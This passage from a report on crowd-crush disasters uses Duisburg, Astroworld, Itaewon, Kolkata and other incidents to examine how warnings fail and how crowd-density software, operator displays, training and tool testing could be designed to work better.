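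The danger built up slowly and visibly. The Independent describes tens of thousands of supporters held for hours in increasingly crushed queues. Ticket checks on the approach formed a bottleneck, and the crowd built up again at the turnstiles. Phil Scraton and four colleagues had earlier collected 485 written testimonies, which also describe bottlenecks and crushing, according to Leigh Day's *UEFA claim lawyers welcome Professor Phil Scraton's report on Champions League Final* (2022). Leigh Day represented injured supporters and so had an interest in the findings, but the review reached a similar conclusion.

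The authorities first blamed the supporters. SportsMax's *UEFA 'primarily responsible' for Champions League final 'near-miss', report finds* (2023) reports that the panel rejected the claim that thousands of Liverpool supporters with fake tickets had caused the trouble. The expectation of hooliganism had shaped the policing plan, and Keele University's *Report finds supporters were not to blame for Champions League Final fiasco* calls the policing approach flawed. The panel found the parallels with Hillsborough "palpable".

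Some real disorder made the scene harder to interpret. Police fired tear gas at disorderly groups of local people and used pepper spray on supporters with valid tickets who were trying to get in. The panel found, in a passage quoted by This Is Anfield, that this made the dangerous conditions outside the turnstiles worse. Tear gas may scatter a group in an open street, but people in a packed queue cannot move away from it.

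Several organisations could have acted. The panel held UEFA primarily responsible and found that it had "marginalised" its own safety and security unit, according to The Irish Times' *Uefa review into Champions League final chaos finds Uefa had primary responsibility* (2023). Sky Sports reports that French authorities had made no risk assessment of the venue, and there was no contingency plan. The organisers delayed the kick-off, which gave people more time to get in but did not remove the bottleneck.

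A flow forecast could have been more useful here than a density map. If 100 people a minute reach a checkpoint that can pass 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute, or 2,400 an hour, even when everyone in it is sober, patient and has a valid ticket. Counting people on both sides of the checkpoint would have revealed this shortfall long before density became dangerous. The share of tickets rejected by the scanners could also have replaced a guess about forgeries. Together, these two figures would probably have made the authorities' explanation harder to defend.

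Density maps and forecasts would not necessarily have changed what the police did. A density map would have shown the same dense patch whether people were waiting or trying to force their way in, and officers who expected an attack on the gates could have taken it as a reason to use more gas. A forecast could not have created a second route or given UEFA's safety unit more influence. Some data may have been missing in Paris, but the plan was based on the wrong expectation before anyone arrived.

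### Bengaluru, 2025

On 4 June 2025, hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Bengaluru, India, to celebrate the cricket team Royal Challengers Bengaluru (RCB), which had won the Indian Premier League the night before. Eleven people died and more than 50 were injured in a crush outside the Chinnaswamy Stadium.

The state government appointed a retired judge, John Michael D'Cunha, to investigate. His inquiry found that the celebration had gone ahead without the required permission. The organisers had not submitted a crowd estimate, a traffic plan or contact details, according to The Week's *Stadium stampede Inquiry commission blames organisers senior police officials for tragedy* (2025). ESPNcricinfo's *Probe panel deems Chinnaswamy 'unsafe' for large-scale events*, which draws on the inquiry's report, reports that the stadium's design is unsuitable for mass gatherings.

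Here, unlike at Hillsborough, the number of people to expect was missing from the start. A model trained on earlier events would probably not have supplied it, because a title celebration arranged overnight has no close precedent. The forecasts for Scheveningen's Beach Stadium failed merely because they lacked an event calendar. A live count from the mobile network or the city's trains could have shown how many people were on their way. Such a count need not be precise. If 200,000 people head for a stadium that holds 35,000, the other 165,000 need 82,500 square metres to stand at 2 people per square metre, which is more than eleven football pitches.

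With such a figure, the authorities could have moved the celebration, postponed it or announced early that the stadium was full. Whether they would have done so is again a judgement. A density display at the gates would have helped much less, because by the time it showed a dangerous crowd, more people would have been filling the streets behind. Closing the gates of a full stadium protects the people inside but makes the crowd outside grow.

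Staff also lacked the means to act on a warning. Eastern Eye's *State govt report blames RCB, DNA Networks and KSCA for Bengaluru stampede* describes a status report that the state submitted to the High Court. According to that report, there were no signs, no loudspeakers for instructions and no trained staff to manage the crowd at the gates. An operator who saw the danger on a screen would have had no quick way to tell people at the back to stop. The report is the state's own account, not a court finding, and the state had an interest in blaming the organisers.

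Responsibility is still disputed. The News Minute's *Bengaluru stampede* cites a newspaper report that the inquiry mainly blamed the police for failing to control the crowd. The state cabinet accepted the findings and approved legal action against the organisers. However, IANS's *K'taka govt exonerates three IPS officers in Chinnaswamy stampede case* (2026) reports that the state closed its disciplinary cases against three senior police officers in July 2026. This administrative decision concerned three individuals and did not establish what caused the crush.

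The day after that decision, the opposition leader in the state assembly alleged that an official had insisted on one of the day's two celebrations despite police warnings, according to IANS's *Who killed 11 innocents?* (2026). If the allegation is true, the police had foreseen the danger without software, and a forecast would have helped only if the official had given it more weight than the police warnings.

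## Festival incidents: passing on a warning and acting in time

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can change where the crowd is going. At the Love Parade in Duisburg, the Astroworld festival in Houston and a Halloween night in Seoul, people at the scene reported danger before anyone died. In Duisburg the warning was held up between the organiser and the police. In Houston a decision was made but was held up on its way to the stage, and in Seoul the warning was held up at the emergency call service.

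### Duisburg, 2010

The traffic engineer Jürgen Gerlach was the court's expert in the Love Parade trial. His *Fachliche Aufbereitung von Ursachen der tragischen Ereignisse bei der Loveparade Duisburg 2010* (2021) reconstructs the day from nearly 1,000 hours of video, recorded police radio messages and witness testimony. The reconstruction is an expert's judgement, because the court ended the trial in May 2020 without a verdict, before hearing all the evidence. The judges relied on Gerlach's written report when they explained the causes to the victims' families.

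To reach the festival ground, visitors had to enter a road tunnel from either end and climb a ramp from the middle of it. People going home used the same ramp. It was 26 metres wide, but fences that workers had forgotten to remove narrowed the passage to 10.6 metres. A narrower side ramp was meant as a second way out. Stewards controlled the inflow at a row of gates at each end of the tunnel.

At the top of the ramp, visitors met a slow parade of music trucks. Some stopped to look, and the others had to squeeze into the crowd following the trucks. From about 14:15, a queue grew back down the ramp.

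The festival as a whole was far from full when people in the queue pushed over fences and climbed the banks beside the ramp at 15:30. Gerlach estimates that about 72,000 people were past the gates by then, 29% of the 250,000 that the permit allowed at once. The agencies had agreed to hold a conference call when average occupancy reached 80%. If that meant 80% of the permitted number, the threshold was 200,000 people, and no more than 118,000 entered all day. Nobody called a conference about the ramp. An automatic alert based on total attendance would also have missed the danger, which came from one blocked passage.

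| Time | Sign or decision | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Police radio for stewards to keep arrivals moving | Video shows hardly any stewards doing this |
| 14:21 | The organiser's entrance team asks for a police officer to come | Officers arrive at about 15:30 |
| 15:33 | Police on the ramp radio a plan to close the gates and block the ramp | Police command learns only about the gates |
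| 15:53 to 15:55 | Stewards close the gates at both ends of the tunnel | The east gates reopen after 4 minutes, the west gates after 7 |
| 16:12 | A line of police closes the ramp in both directions | People collect above and below it |
| 16:15 to 16:24 | All three police lines give way | The two crowds meet and block each other |
| 16:45 to 16:49 | People fall and pile up near a staircase | The west gates close for good at about 16:55, the east gates at about 17:10 |

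#### From the first request to the first cordon

The organiser's entrance team worked in a container at the foot of the ramp and saw the queue early. Gerlach calculates that 80 minutes passed between the team's first request to the police and the first measure. Drawing on public videos and documents, Helbing and Mukerji (2012) list several possible reasons for the delay in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*. According to the organiser, the liaison officer meant to contact the police had no working radio or mobile phone. The police were also changing shifts between 15:12 and 15:34.

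The entrance team proposed closing the gates, blocking the main ramp, letting people in by the side ramp and using stewards to clear the top. The police officers on the spot agreed, but put their first two cordons (lines of officers blocking the route) in the tunnel. They thought people would be easier to hold there because the festival was out of sight. Departing visitors then came down the ramp behind these officers, so the police formed a third cordon halfway up. They chose the gap between the forgotten fences because it needed the fewest officers.

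The plan cleared the queue at the top, but it required the gates to stay shut for about ten minutes. They did not stay shut, because the crowd outside was pressing so hard against the fences that stewards let people through to protect those at the front. Stewards at the east gates said they had decided this themselves, while Gerlach found no conclusive evidence of who had ordered the west gates open. The entrance team knew by about 16:00 that the west gates could not be kept shut, but the officers in the cordons believed those gates were closed.

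More than 8,000 people entered the tunnel before the third cordon gave way, and about 25,000 had entered by the time both entrances closed for good. On average, about 340 people a minute passed through the gates while they were officially closed.

#### Who could see what

Only the police command room had access to all the video, which came from the organiser's 17 cameras, two police cameras at the gates and a helicopter. The organiser could not see the crowds outside the gates because it had no cameras there and the police did not share theirs.

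The command room did not know that its own officers had closed the ramp. The radio message of 15:33 mentioned the ramp closure, but the group that received the message apparently passed on only the closing of the gates. Police radio was poor that day, with noise, weak reception and several people talking at once, but Gerlach found no sign that a technical fault had caused this omission.

One organiser camera showed the third cordon clearly, and from 16:17 a police camera also showed the west gates open. Someone who knew the plan and looked at both pictures could have seen that it was failing half an hour before people fell in a pile. A density map of the ramp would have added little at 14:15, since police and organiser had both noticed the queue. A live count of people passing each gate, displayed next to the order to close it, would have been more useful. Whether anyone would have reacted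 to the count in time is a matter of judgement, but it would at least have been evidence against what the officers in the tunnel believed.

#### The view from the crowd

Visitors at the bottom of the ramp could not tell where to go. Some thought the route up was closed, probably because people trying to leave were blocking it and the fences beside the gap looked like a barrier. They headed for a lamp post, the entrance team's container and a narrow staircase, and the pressure grew at all three.

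Nobody could redirect the crowd. The organiser was required to have loudspeakers, but Helbing and Mukerji report that there was no working equipment when a police officer asked for an announcement at about 14:00. At about 16:40, police cars in the city began announcing that the festival was full, which may have kept some people away but could not help those already on the ramp. The first announcement on the ramp seems to have come at around 17:30, from a loudspeaker vehicle.

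The climbing was also easy to misread. Helbing and Mukerji argue that security staff may have thought the climbers were impatient visitors storming the festival, when they were trying to escape. Gerlach thinks that the first climbers, from about 16:23, were mostly impatient or enjoying themselves, and that the situation became life-threatening at about 16:30. If Gerlach is right, climbing went from a sign of impatience to a sign of danger within minutes, and neither an officer nor software could have detected the change from the climbing alone. The misreading resembles the one at Hillsborough, but police in Duisburg had already been trying to relieve the congestion for half an hour.

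#### What could still have been done

According to the Landgericht Duisburg's press release *Loveparade-Strafverfahren eingestellt* (2020), several measures could have prevented the disaster or made it less severe even on the day. The organiser and the police could have coordinated the closing of the gates and the barriers further out, sent more stewards to the top of the ramp or temporarily halted the trucks. They could also have stopped people from entering the festival, or stopped trains to keep people from reaching the city.

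The last of these measures would have needed a long lead time. People on the tracks disrupted the railway from about 15:26 to 16:51, and only five trains ran instead of about 45. Stewards still had to open the gates at around 16:00 because of pressure from people who had arrived earlier or by other routes.

A simple calculation before the event would have given far more warning. Still's expert report for the case, which Helbing and Mukerji summarise, multiplies the narrowest width of the ramp by the Green Guide's maximum flow:

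10.59 metres × 82 people per metre per minute × 60 minutes ≈ 52,100 people an hour

The organiser expected 145,000 people an hour in both directions between 17:00 and 18:00. Helbing and Mukerji object that this expected flow does not explain the crush, because far fewer people came and no significant queue formed at the gap until the police began to control it. The calculation would have shown that the plan could not work, but it would not have shown when or where the plan would fail.

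At about 18:00, officials decided to let the Love Parade continue because emptying the ground too quickly might have caused another crush. Ending an event is therefore not always the safest response to an emergency. In Houston, however, the people in danger were in front of the stage and the performance was still going on.

### Houston, 2021

Ten people died after a crowd crush during the rapper Travis Scott's concert at Astroworld on 5 November 2021. Houston police later released 1,266 pages of evidence, including interviews and text messages, and the news site Houston Landing examined them. A grand jury declined to charge Scott or five others.

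| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| A minute before Scott came on | Reece Wheeler, a festival coordinator in the command centre, texted a security manager that people looked panicked and things could soon get worse |
| About 21:15 | People in the crowd began shouting for someone to stop the show |
| 21:25 | The director told producers in the production trailer that a crane operator had reported people dying |
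| 21:26 | Scott asked the crowd to make way for medical staff, then carried on |
| 21:38 | The promoter, Live Nation, agreed to end the concert early |
| 22:13 | Scott left the stage |

This danger could be recognised without sensors. From the command centre, Wheeler could see unconscious people being passed over the heads of the crowd. The security manager agreed that it could get worse. During the concert, Wheeler wrote again that someone would end up dead, adding "I would pull the plug but that's just me". The message reads as the opinion of someone who did not expect to make the decision. Wheeler wanted to be on record as not having advised that the concert continue.

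The concert ended 48 minutes after the report in the production trailer. The promoter agreed to stop it after 13 minutes, so the other 35 minutes of delay came after the decision. A faster alert could have shortened only the time before the promoter agreed.

Accounts of those 35 minutes conflict. One backstage engineer told police that, well before the guest singer Drake came on, Scott heard through an earpiece that three people had died. A second engineer remembered a message about two bodies. The colleague who spoke to Scott said the instruction was only to finish after Drake's set, and assumed the reason was a curfew. Scott told police he learned that the show had to end but not that there was an emergency. A recording exists, but investigators could not make out the words.

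Even if the message was as urgent as the engineers remembered, it seems to have contained no order to stop immediately. Marty Wallgren, a security executive, told police that Scott's representatives dismissed requests to end the show at 10 p.m. because Drake had three more songs. The staff were waiting for Scott to finish, but he expected that in a real emergency one of them would "hit the button or pull the plug".

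According to Houston Landing, Paul Wertheimer, an expert on crowd disasters, pointed out that the police report leaves the most important questions unanswered: who said what to whom about stopping the show, and what the protocol was. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether staff ignored a clear procedure or never had one.

Scott's own check on the crowd was also unreliable. At 21:26, after noticing an ambulance, he asked people to raise a middle finger if everybody was all right. Thousands of comfortable people could respond, so the missing hands of a few dozen people with trapped arms would not have been visible from the stage. Questioning a crowd can give false reassurance, just as a dashboard that shows no alerts can.

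### Seoul, 2022

On 29 October 2022, Halloween crowds filled a sloping alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. Officially recognised victims now number 160, including a local trader who later died from the trauma, according to 장 (2026), *이태원 특조위 조사기한 1년 연장…“새 각오로 진상규명 임하겠다*.

At Itaewon, the first clear warnings came from the public. BBC's *Itaewon crush* (2022) describes a call to the police emergency number at 18:34 from someone who had just got out of the alley. The caller explained that people could not get down because others kept coming up, and expected a crush. The call came 3 hours and 41 minutes before reports of the disaster itself began arriving in large numbers.

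The police sort emergency calls into five levels, with Code 0 requiring the fastest response. They classified the first call as Code 2, which Asia Business Daily's *Ignoring Flooded 112 Calls... Once Again, the 'Police Responsibility Debate'* describes as a non-emergency level for potential risks. According to Daum's *Emergency calls warned police of tragedy hours before*, they classified one of the 11 calls before the crush as Code 0, seven as Code 1 and three as Code 2. The table shows the calls whose times have been reported, along with the dispatches the police reported in 2022.

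| Time of call | Warning or code | Officers sent, by the 2022 account |
|---|---|---|
| 18:34 | People stuck in the alley may be crushed (Code 2) | Yes |
| 20:09 | | Yes |
| 21:00 | The only Code 0 | Yes |
| 21:02 | Someone is going to die | Yes |
| 21:51 | A very dangerous situation, please come quickly | No |
| 22:11 | We are going to be crushed, with screams in the background | No, although the call handler promised it |

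Michigan Public (2022) also reported that police sent officers on only four occasions, and quoted the national police chief's admission that the response had been inadequate. A special investigation committee published interim findings in October 2026. *We Might Be Crushed to Death* (Park, 2026) reports them under a headline that gives the number of dispatches as zero. If officers went four times, some may have seen the alley and misjudged it, but if none went, nobody checked the warnings.

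There was time to respond until quite late. The calls at about 21:00 came 75 minutes before the crush, far more than the 15 minutes Hoogendoorn allows for extra staff to arrive, while the one at 22:11 left only four. A single call about a crowded alley on Halloween may not seem urgent, and a call handler who judges each one separately may miss the much stronger evidence of eleven calls from the same place within four hours. Software that grouped calls by location could have alerted a supervisor, but this would have helped only if someone was responsible for acting on the alert.

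The police also had few people to send. 이데일리's *현장 경비기동대 0명"…이태원참사 막을 경찰 없었다* (2026) reports the committee's finding that the police had not deployed a single riot-police unit to manage the crowd. The committee also found a weak chain of command and delays in passing on orders, according to 서울신문's *이태원 구조 도왔던 아들… 4년간 트라우마 겪다 세상 등져* (2026). A higher code would have produced a faster decision, but the unit best suited to controlling the alley would still have had to come from elsewhere.

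These findings are provisional. Critics said the interim report mostly repeated what was already public and neglected the families' questions, according to 이데일리's *이태원 특조위, 출범 2년 만에 낸 '빈손 보고서'…유족들 '분통'(종합)* (2026). The committee now has until 16 September 2027 to finish.

#### Density cameras since the disaster

After 2022, Seoul's city government introduced cameras with software that estimates the number of people per square metre. It planned to have about 900 of these cameras in 71 busy areas by the end of 2023. The software raises alerts in stages as density rises, and the city shares these alerts with district offices, the police and the fire service.

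An alert based on a measurement removes one weakness of the response in Itaewon, because it does not depend on how a call handler judges a frightened caller. It can also reach several organisations at once. Someone still has to decide which of them responds, or each may assume that another has sent people.

It is hard to tell how much the cameras have contributed to safety, because the authorities also sent many more police and officials to Halloween crowds and put up fences to separate people walking in opposite directions. Any of these measures could explain a Halloween without a crush. As in the French trial, the extra staff may have left little need for the software.

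To separate the effects, the city would have to record when each alert came, whether officers in the street had already noticed the crowding, and what they did differently because of the alert. It could also compare similar streets that have the same number of officers but where only some control rooms receive the alerts. Counting alerts or police deployments would not separate the effects, because both go up on busy nights.

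### Prayagraj, 2025

The 2025 Kumbh Mela at Prayagraj, in northern India, was one of the largest gatherings in the world and used automated monitoring. Before it began, police said AI cameras would estimate crowd density and alert a command centre when an area became too full. In the early hours of 29 January, the main bathing day, a crowd crush near the meeting point of the Ganges and the Yamuna killed at least 30 people.

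Police said that part of the crowd broke through barriers and trampled pilgrims who were waiting on the ground to bathe. That account suggests that density alerts are less reliable when people are lying down. A person lying down takes up nearly a square metre, so sleeping pilgrims can cover most of the ground at a density of about 1 per square metre, which counts as comfortable under a threshold meant for standing crowds. The software might also fail to detect people under blankets in the dark. Whether either problem occurred that night is unknown, and the barriers could have given way even if the control room had a correct alert.

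The state government appointed a three-member judicial commission. To judge whether the monitoring worked, an inquiry would need the density readings for the riverbank in the hours before the crush, the times of any alerts and a record of who received them. High readings that drew no response would suggest a failure in the command chain, while low readings would suggest a problem with the cameras, the software or the alert threshold.

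Estimates of the death toll differ because people disagree about which deaths to count. The official count of 30 covered the crush at the riverbank, and the state later raised the total to 37 by including deaths elsewhere. In June 2025, a BBC investigation that traced bereaved families put the toll at 82 or more.

The dispute also affects any evaluation of the software. If there were four separate crushes that day and the cameras detected one, the detection rate would be 25%, but anyone working from an official record that recognised only the detected crush would calculate 100%.

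### Kolkata, 2026

On the night of 17 October 2026, 19 people died and 25 were injured at a Durga Puja pandal in north Kolkata. A pandal is a temporary structure that houses an image of the goddess during the festival. A senior police officer said poor crowd management and a misleading announcement may have triggered the rush, according to Daily Pioneer's *Kolkata stampede* (2026).

According to the police account in IANS's *Kolkata stampede* (2026), when it suddenly started raining, people waiting outside pushed in for shelter, while those inside did not want to leave. Police say someone then announced that the structure might collapse and that everyone should get out immediately. People rushed to leave, and some headed for the entrance, against those still coming in. Senjo (2026) reports in *Kolkata stampede* that investigators are examining why the exit was congested while the entrance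 stayed open.

The rain alone could have filled the pandal quickly. Suppose 40 people normally enter and 40 leave each minute. If rain raises the number entering to 60 and lowers the number leaving to 20, the pandal gains 40 people a minute, or 200 in five minutes. A density sensor inside would register the increase, but only someone who knew about the rain would expect it to continue.

An order to evacuate increases the number of people trying to leave at once, but the exit's capacity stays the same. Suppose 800 people try to get out through an exit 2 metres wide. At the Green Guide's maximum flow, that takes almost five minutes, even if nobody blocks the way. People who believe the roof is about to fall will not expect to have five minutes, so they have good reason to try any opening they can see, including the entrance.

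Announcing a collapse can therefore physically move a crowd, just as opening a gate can. Alerts usually go first to an operator, who can check them before anyone acts, but an announcement reaches everyone at once, and people may act on a false one before anyone can correct it. In Kolkata, telling the people outside to stay where they were might have relieved the pressure, but stewards would probably also have had to hold the entrance, since people were getting wet.

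Duisburg had no loudspeakers to direct visitors when they needed it. The organisers in Kolkata had a public address system, but police were still trying to trace whoever had used it to give the warning, according to IANS's *Kolkata stampede probe* (2026). The authority to manage an event therefore includes control over the microphone. Whoever makes an announcement also needs to know which exits are clear, because telling people to leave immediately is dangerous when the way out is already full.

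The cause is not yet settled. Hindustan Times' *Kolkata stampede toll at 19; 7 held as Bengal govt orders SIT* (2026) reports seven arrests and plans for a special investigation team, amid mutual accusations over crowd control. All of these accounts date from the first days after the disaster. Anyone who might be held responsible for a congested exit and an open entrance also has a reason to blame a false alarm.

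## Designing tools, procedures and training around these limits

In Duisburg, Houston and Seoul, people at the scene recognised the danger, but nobody acted effectively on their warnings in time. More accurate sensors would have done little to fix this, so the most direct remedies are changes to what happens after an alert.

### Agreeing the action before the event

An operator who gets an alert without an agreed response first has to work out whom to call and what to ask for. Planners can avoid this by pairing each threshold with an action and naming a person who may order it without asking anyone else. They can calculate the threshold backwards from the density they want to avoid:

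threshold = limit − (inflow − outflow) × response time / area

In the earlier example, an area of 200 square metres gains one person a second. Staff need five minutes to check, decide and close the gate, and people who have already passed it keep arriving for another 100 seconds. The area gains 400 people in that time, or 2 per square metre, so the alert threshold has to be 3 per square metre to keep the density from passing 5. If the operator is authorised to close the gate without first spending two minutes reaching someone more senior, the threshold can rise to 3.6, which also prevents some false alerts. If the outflow drops to 1.5 people a second, the two thresholds fall to 2 and 2.9, so planners should assume a slow exit.

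A plan for this area might look like this:

| Signal | Action | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people per m², with more entering than leaving | Close the gate and send arrivals to the second entrance | Operator |
| No new picture from the camera for one minute | Send a steward to look | Operator |
| 4 people per m² and still rising | Hold people back at the station | Safety officer |
| People falling or struggling to breathe | Stop the music and start the rescue | Safety officer or stage manager |

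The evidence for such plans comes from past incidents, not trials. Their success also depends on choosing the right signal, since an attendance threshold like Duisburg's can miss the danger on one ramp. Closing a gate in response to a false alert creates a risk too, because people build up outside it. The first action should therefore be one that staff can quickly reverse.

A second check filters out false alerts but takes time. At RATP, operators in a separate room checked each alert and phoned the security control centre, which decided whether to send anyone. The Comité d'évaluation reports that two people checked doubtful cases together, and asks whether joint checks should become more common. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than students working alone, which is a reason to give the two people different jobs, such as having one study the picture while the other calls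 a steward.

### Stopping a show

At Astroworld, most of the delay in stopping the concert came after the promoter had agreed to end it. A stop procedure is meant to shorten that part of the delay. WA Health advises planning the procedure in advance, but this helps only if the plan covers who gives the order, who speaks to the performer and in what words, and what happens to the sound, lights and screens.

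The plan also has to cover a performer who keeps performing, as Scott did. A written rule could require the sound engineer to turn the music down 30 seconds after the order to stop the show, whatever is happening on stage.

A rehearsal shows whether the procedure works and how long it takes, and planners can put the measured time into the formula above. The crew should also rehearse failures, such as a dead headset or a safety officer who doesn't answer. Rehearsals take up stage time on a busy day, and the performer's team has to take part.

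Stopping a concert suddenly can also be dangerous, because everyone may head for the exits at once, as officials in Duisburg feared. A procedure therefore needs an option to pause the show, with the lights up and clear instructions to step back, as well as an option to end it. Accounts of disasters support having both options, but they cannot show how many minutes a rehearsal saves.

### Displays that mark missing and uncertain data

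During the Olympics, SNCF's operators could open any of 11,000 cameras in stations around Paris, but the software was used to detect dense crowds on only 50 of them, according to the Comité d'évaluation. RATP changed its selection of 250 to 300 cameras every two or three days to follow the programme of events, so a station could have density alerts on Monday and none on Thursday. If a map colours both covered and uncovered areas green, the operator cannot tell a safe place from an unmonitored one, a problem that colouring uncovered areas grey would correct.

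The age of each reading also matters. In the example above, density rises by 0.3 people per square metre every minute, so if the picture freezes when density is 3, the real density five minutes later is 4.5. A display can show the time since the last new picture and remove the reading once it is too old to use.

Staff can also create a blind area by turning or zooming a camera, which upsets the settings. For this reason, the Paris police concluded that the software needs its own fixed cameras. After the film festival, Cannes got a page that listed technical faults, but someone had to remember to check it because it sent no alerts.

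A display can show uncertainty as a range, such as 4 to 6 people per square metre, and prompt a check when the upper end passes the threshold. Using the upper end effectively lowers the threshold, so it produces more alerts. The experiments described earlier leave it unclear whether showing uncertainty improves decisions.

Warnings about missing data can also become a nuisance. On SNCF's network, almost the whole density map would be grey for missing data, and a weak 4G connection could set off a fault warning every few minutes. Planners can limit the nuisance by marking the places where a crush is most likely and requiring a response to missing data only there.

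### Whether to show the reason for an alert

RATP wanted the software to mark what had set off an alert, while SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture without being influenced by a mark. Cannes's police also stressed that officers should search actively. The trial could not show which approach was better, because both products could display such marks only during setup.

Some experiments support SNCF's caution. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explaining the advice made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct.

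RATP's position also has experimental support. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. A box around an abandoned object makes checking easy because the operator can see at once if the object is, for example, a cleaning bucket, but an operator shown a box around a dense crowd still has to find out whether people can get out. For density, showing the flow through the nearest exit over the past ten minutes would be more useful.

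Another approach is to have people form their own judgement first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make meals healthier with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least.

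A control room could combine the two positions by showing the operator the plain picture, asking for a judgement and then revealing the mark. The judgement would not be fully independent, because the operator would still know that the software had detected something. If each alert took ten seconds longer, the extra work would have been about 17 minutes a day for RATP during the Olympics and more than eight hours a day at the Cannes film festival, which had roughly 3,000 alerts a day. This procedure would not help with events the software misses, since it starts only when there is an alert. None of the three experiments involved a live crowd.

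### Training with the tool's failures

Training in the French trial was short. RATP gave about thirty people an hour each, and the Paris police gave operators two hours on settings and record-keeping. SNCF ran three two-hour modules, including one on ethics, and Cannes's supplier gave a day of training at each event. The Comité d'évaluation explains that the software was easy to learn. But an operator can learn to close an alert in a few minutes without learning when the count is likely to be wrong.

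Experiencing an aid's failures seems to work better than hearing about them. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, but this did not protect them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. This was a small laboratory study, but it measured what matters here, whether people check the aid's advice.

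Training exercises for crowd managers could use recorded video with a false alert, a dense crowd that the software misses, and a frozen camera. Trainees should not know which failure is coming. Some clips should contain no failure, or trainees will learn to distrust everything. They should also have to say what they would do, because recognising a dense crowd is only part of the job.

Real events give operators little practice with density alerts, because useful ones are rare. Occasional test alerts during quiet hours would give them more, provided a supervisor can cancel the exercise before anyone sends a team. After their trial, Cannes's managers similarly wanted to avoid automating everything and to require staff to check the software often so that staff kept their skills.

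The main drawback of training is that it takes up staff time just before an event. The Paris police trained fewer than ten operators for the Olympics and about twenty more for the Paralympics. The committee asks whether France should make standard training compulsory, including training on how staff should treat the alerts they receive.

### Staffing the screen and the ground

The number of alerts largely determines how many staff are needed to check them. RATP's 2,085 alerts over the 20 days of the Olympics averaged about 104 a day, which would take less than two hours to check at a minute each. At that rate, Cannes's 3,000 alerts a day would take 50 hours, more than two people could do working around the clock. SNCF needed no extra video staff because its first tests had produced few alerts.

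Monitoring the screen takes staff time even when there are no alerts. The Paris police switched the software on three hours before each event and off two hours after it, so a three-hour match meant an eight-hour shift.

Staff on the ground are at least as important as alerts, since an alert is useless if nobody can reach the crowd. A small festival that can afford one more person may do better with a steward at the narrowest exit than with someone at a screen. The steward can see a locked door, talk to people and start redirecting them immediately. Alerts can also help managers decide where to put staff. RATP used them to adjust how many staff it posted in stations after events.

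### Cannes, before and after

Cannes made many of these changes between the film festival in May 2024 and the Christmas market in December. The table is based on the Comité d'évaluation's account.

| | Film festival | Later events, above all the Christmas market |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Some too high for the software | Fixed, lower and with suitable resolution |
| Thresholds | Lower | Higher, to reduce the operators' workload |
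| Workstation | No multi-screen post, log kept by hand | Several screens, alert window, electronic log |
| Coordination | Poor between services, with little preparation | A national police officer who knew the area and staff, and a supplier on call |
| Cover | Day and night, nine officers in shifts | 11:00 to 20:00 at the market, two officers |

Managers and staff described the drop in false alerts as decisive. The committee attributes the improvement in weapon detection to lower camera positions, better settings and easier contact with the supplier. The liaison officer helped the town police, national police and supplier work together.

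At the Nice-Cannes marathon, the software had the permitted direction of movement backwards, and the supplier did not fix the error before the race ended. At a music awards ceremony, poor coordination with the organisers left alert zones in the wrong places. Cannes now wants organisers to share the positions of barriers and tents much earlier.

The before-and-after comparison was not controlled. Besides the changes in the table, the Christmas market drew a different crowd from the film festival, and staff had months more experience. The market also lasted long enough for technicians to refine the settings. Much of the evidence comes from what staff told a committee member who visited on 11 December. Most importantly, a higher threshold reduces alerts even if detection has not improved, and nobody measured whether the software missed more events.

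During 23 days of setup before the Olympics, 437 of SNCF's 662 alerts (66%) were false, compared with fewer than 20% during the Games. Adjusting the settings probably helped, but the locations and the mix of alerts may also have changed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the adjustments.

Cannes could have separated some of these effects by running the old and new thresholds on the same market footage and counting the false alerts and missed events for each.

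### How to test a tool

#### Staged events

Staff can walk into a closed zone, leave a bag or cover a camera, and record whether the software reacts and how long the response takes. Dumont and de La Gontrie report that SNCF designed a measure of how many real events its software detected, but never calculated it. The calculation would have required staged incidents or a comparison with real ones, and SNCF said there was no time. RATP considered testing crowd movements in a closed station with its own staff, but dropped the idea because it was unsure whether the law allowed this.

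A few successful tests are not enough to show that the software is reliable. If it detects ten intrusions out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

To rehearse a density alert, a control room can temporarily set the threshold at 2 people per square metre and ask 40 volunteers to stand in an area of 20 square metres. This tests the alert, the radio call and the stewards' response, but not whether the software can count people at 5 per square metre, when many are hidden behind others.

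#### Sampling footage for missed events

Suppose software watches 50 cameras for 20 hours, which makes 60,000 one-minute clips. It raises an alert in 300 of them, and 270 of those alerts are correct. Reviewers then watch a random 1,000 of the 59,700 clips without an alert, and find a crowd above the threshold in 2. The estimate is:

missed clips = 2 / 1,000 × 59,700 ≈ 119

miss rate = 119 / (119 + 270) ≈ 31%

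Two clips are very little evidence, and the 95% range for the miss rate is about 5% to 61%. Even if reviewers had found none, the miss rate could have been about 40%.

Reviewers can get a better estimate by sampling mostly from the busiest places and times. Suppose they watch a random 1,000 of the 3,000 clips most likely to show a dense crowd and find 40 misses. That again suggests about 120 missed clips, but the range narrows to 24–38%. They still need a small sample of the other clips, in case the software also misses crowds in unexpected places. They should use timetables and ticket scans to choose the busy clips, because the software's own counts would leave out the crowds it undercounted.

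Watching 1,000 minutes of video takes about 17 hours, which costs little compared with the roughly €0.9 million that Dumont and de La Gontrie give as the budget for the whole French trial. But reviewers have to start soon, because RATP kept the trial footage for only 24 hours, while SNCF had 14 days of recordings and Cannes had 30. Reviewers should work without knowing where the alerts were, and count separate crowds as well as clips, since one crowd can account for many missed minutes.

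#### Comparing decisions with and without the tool

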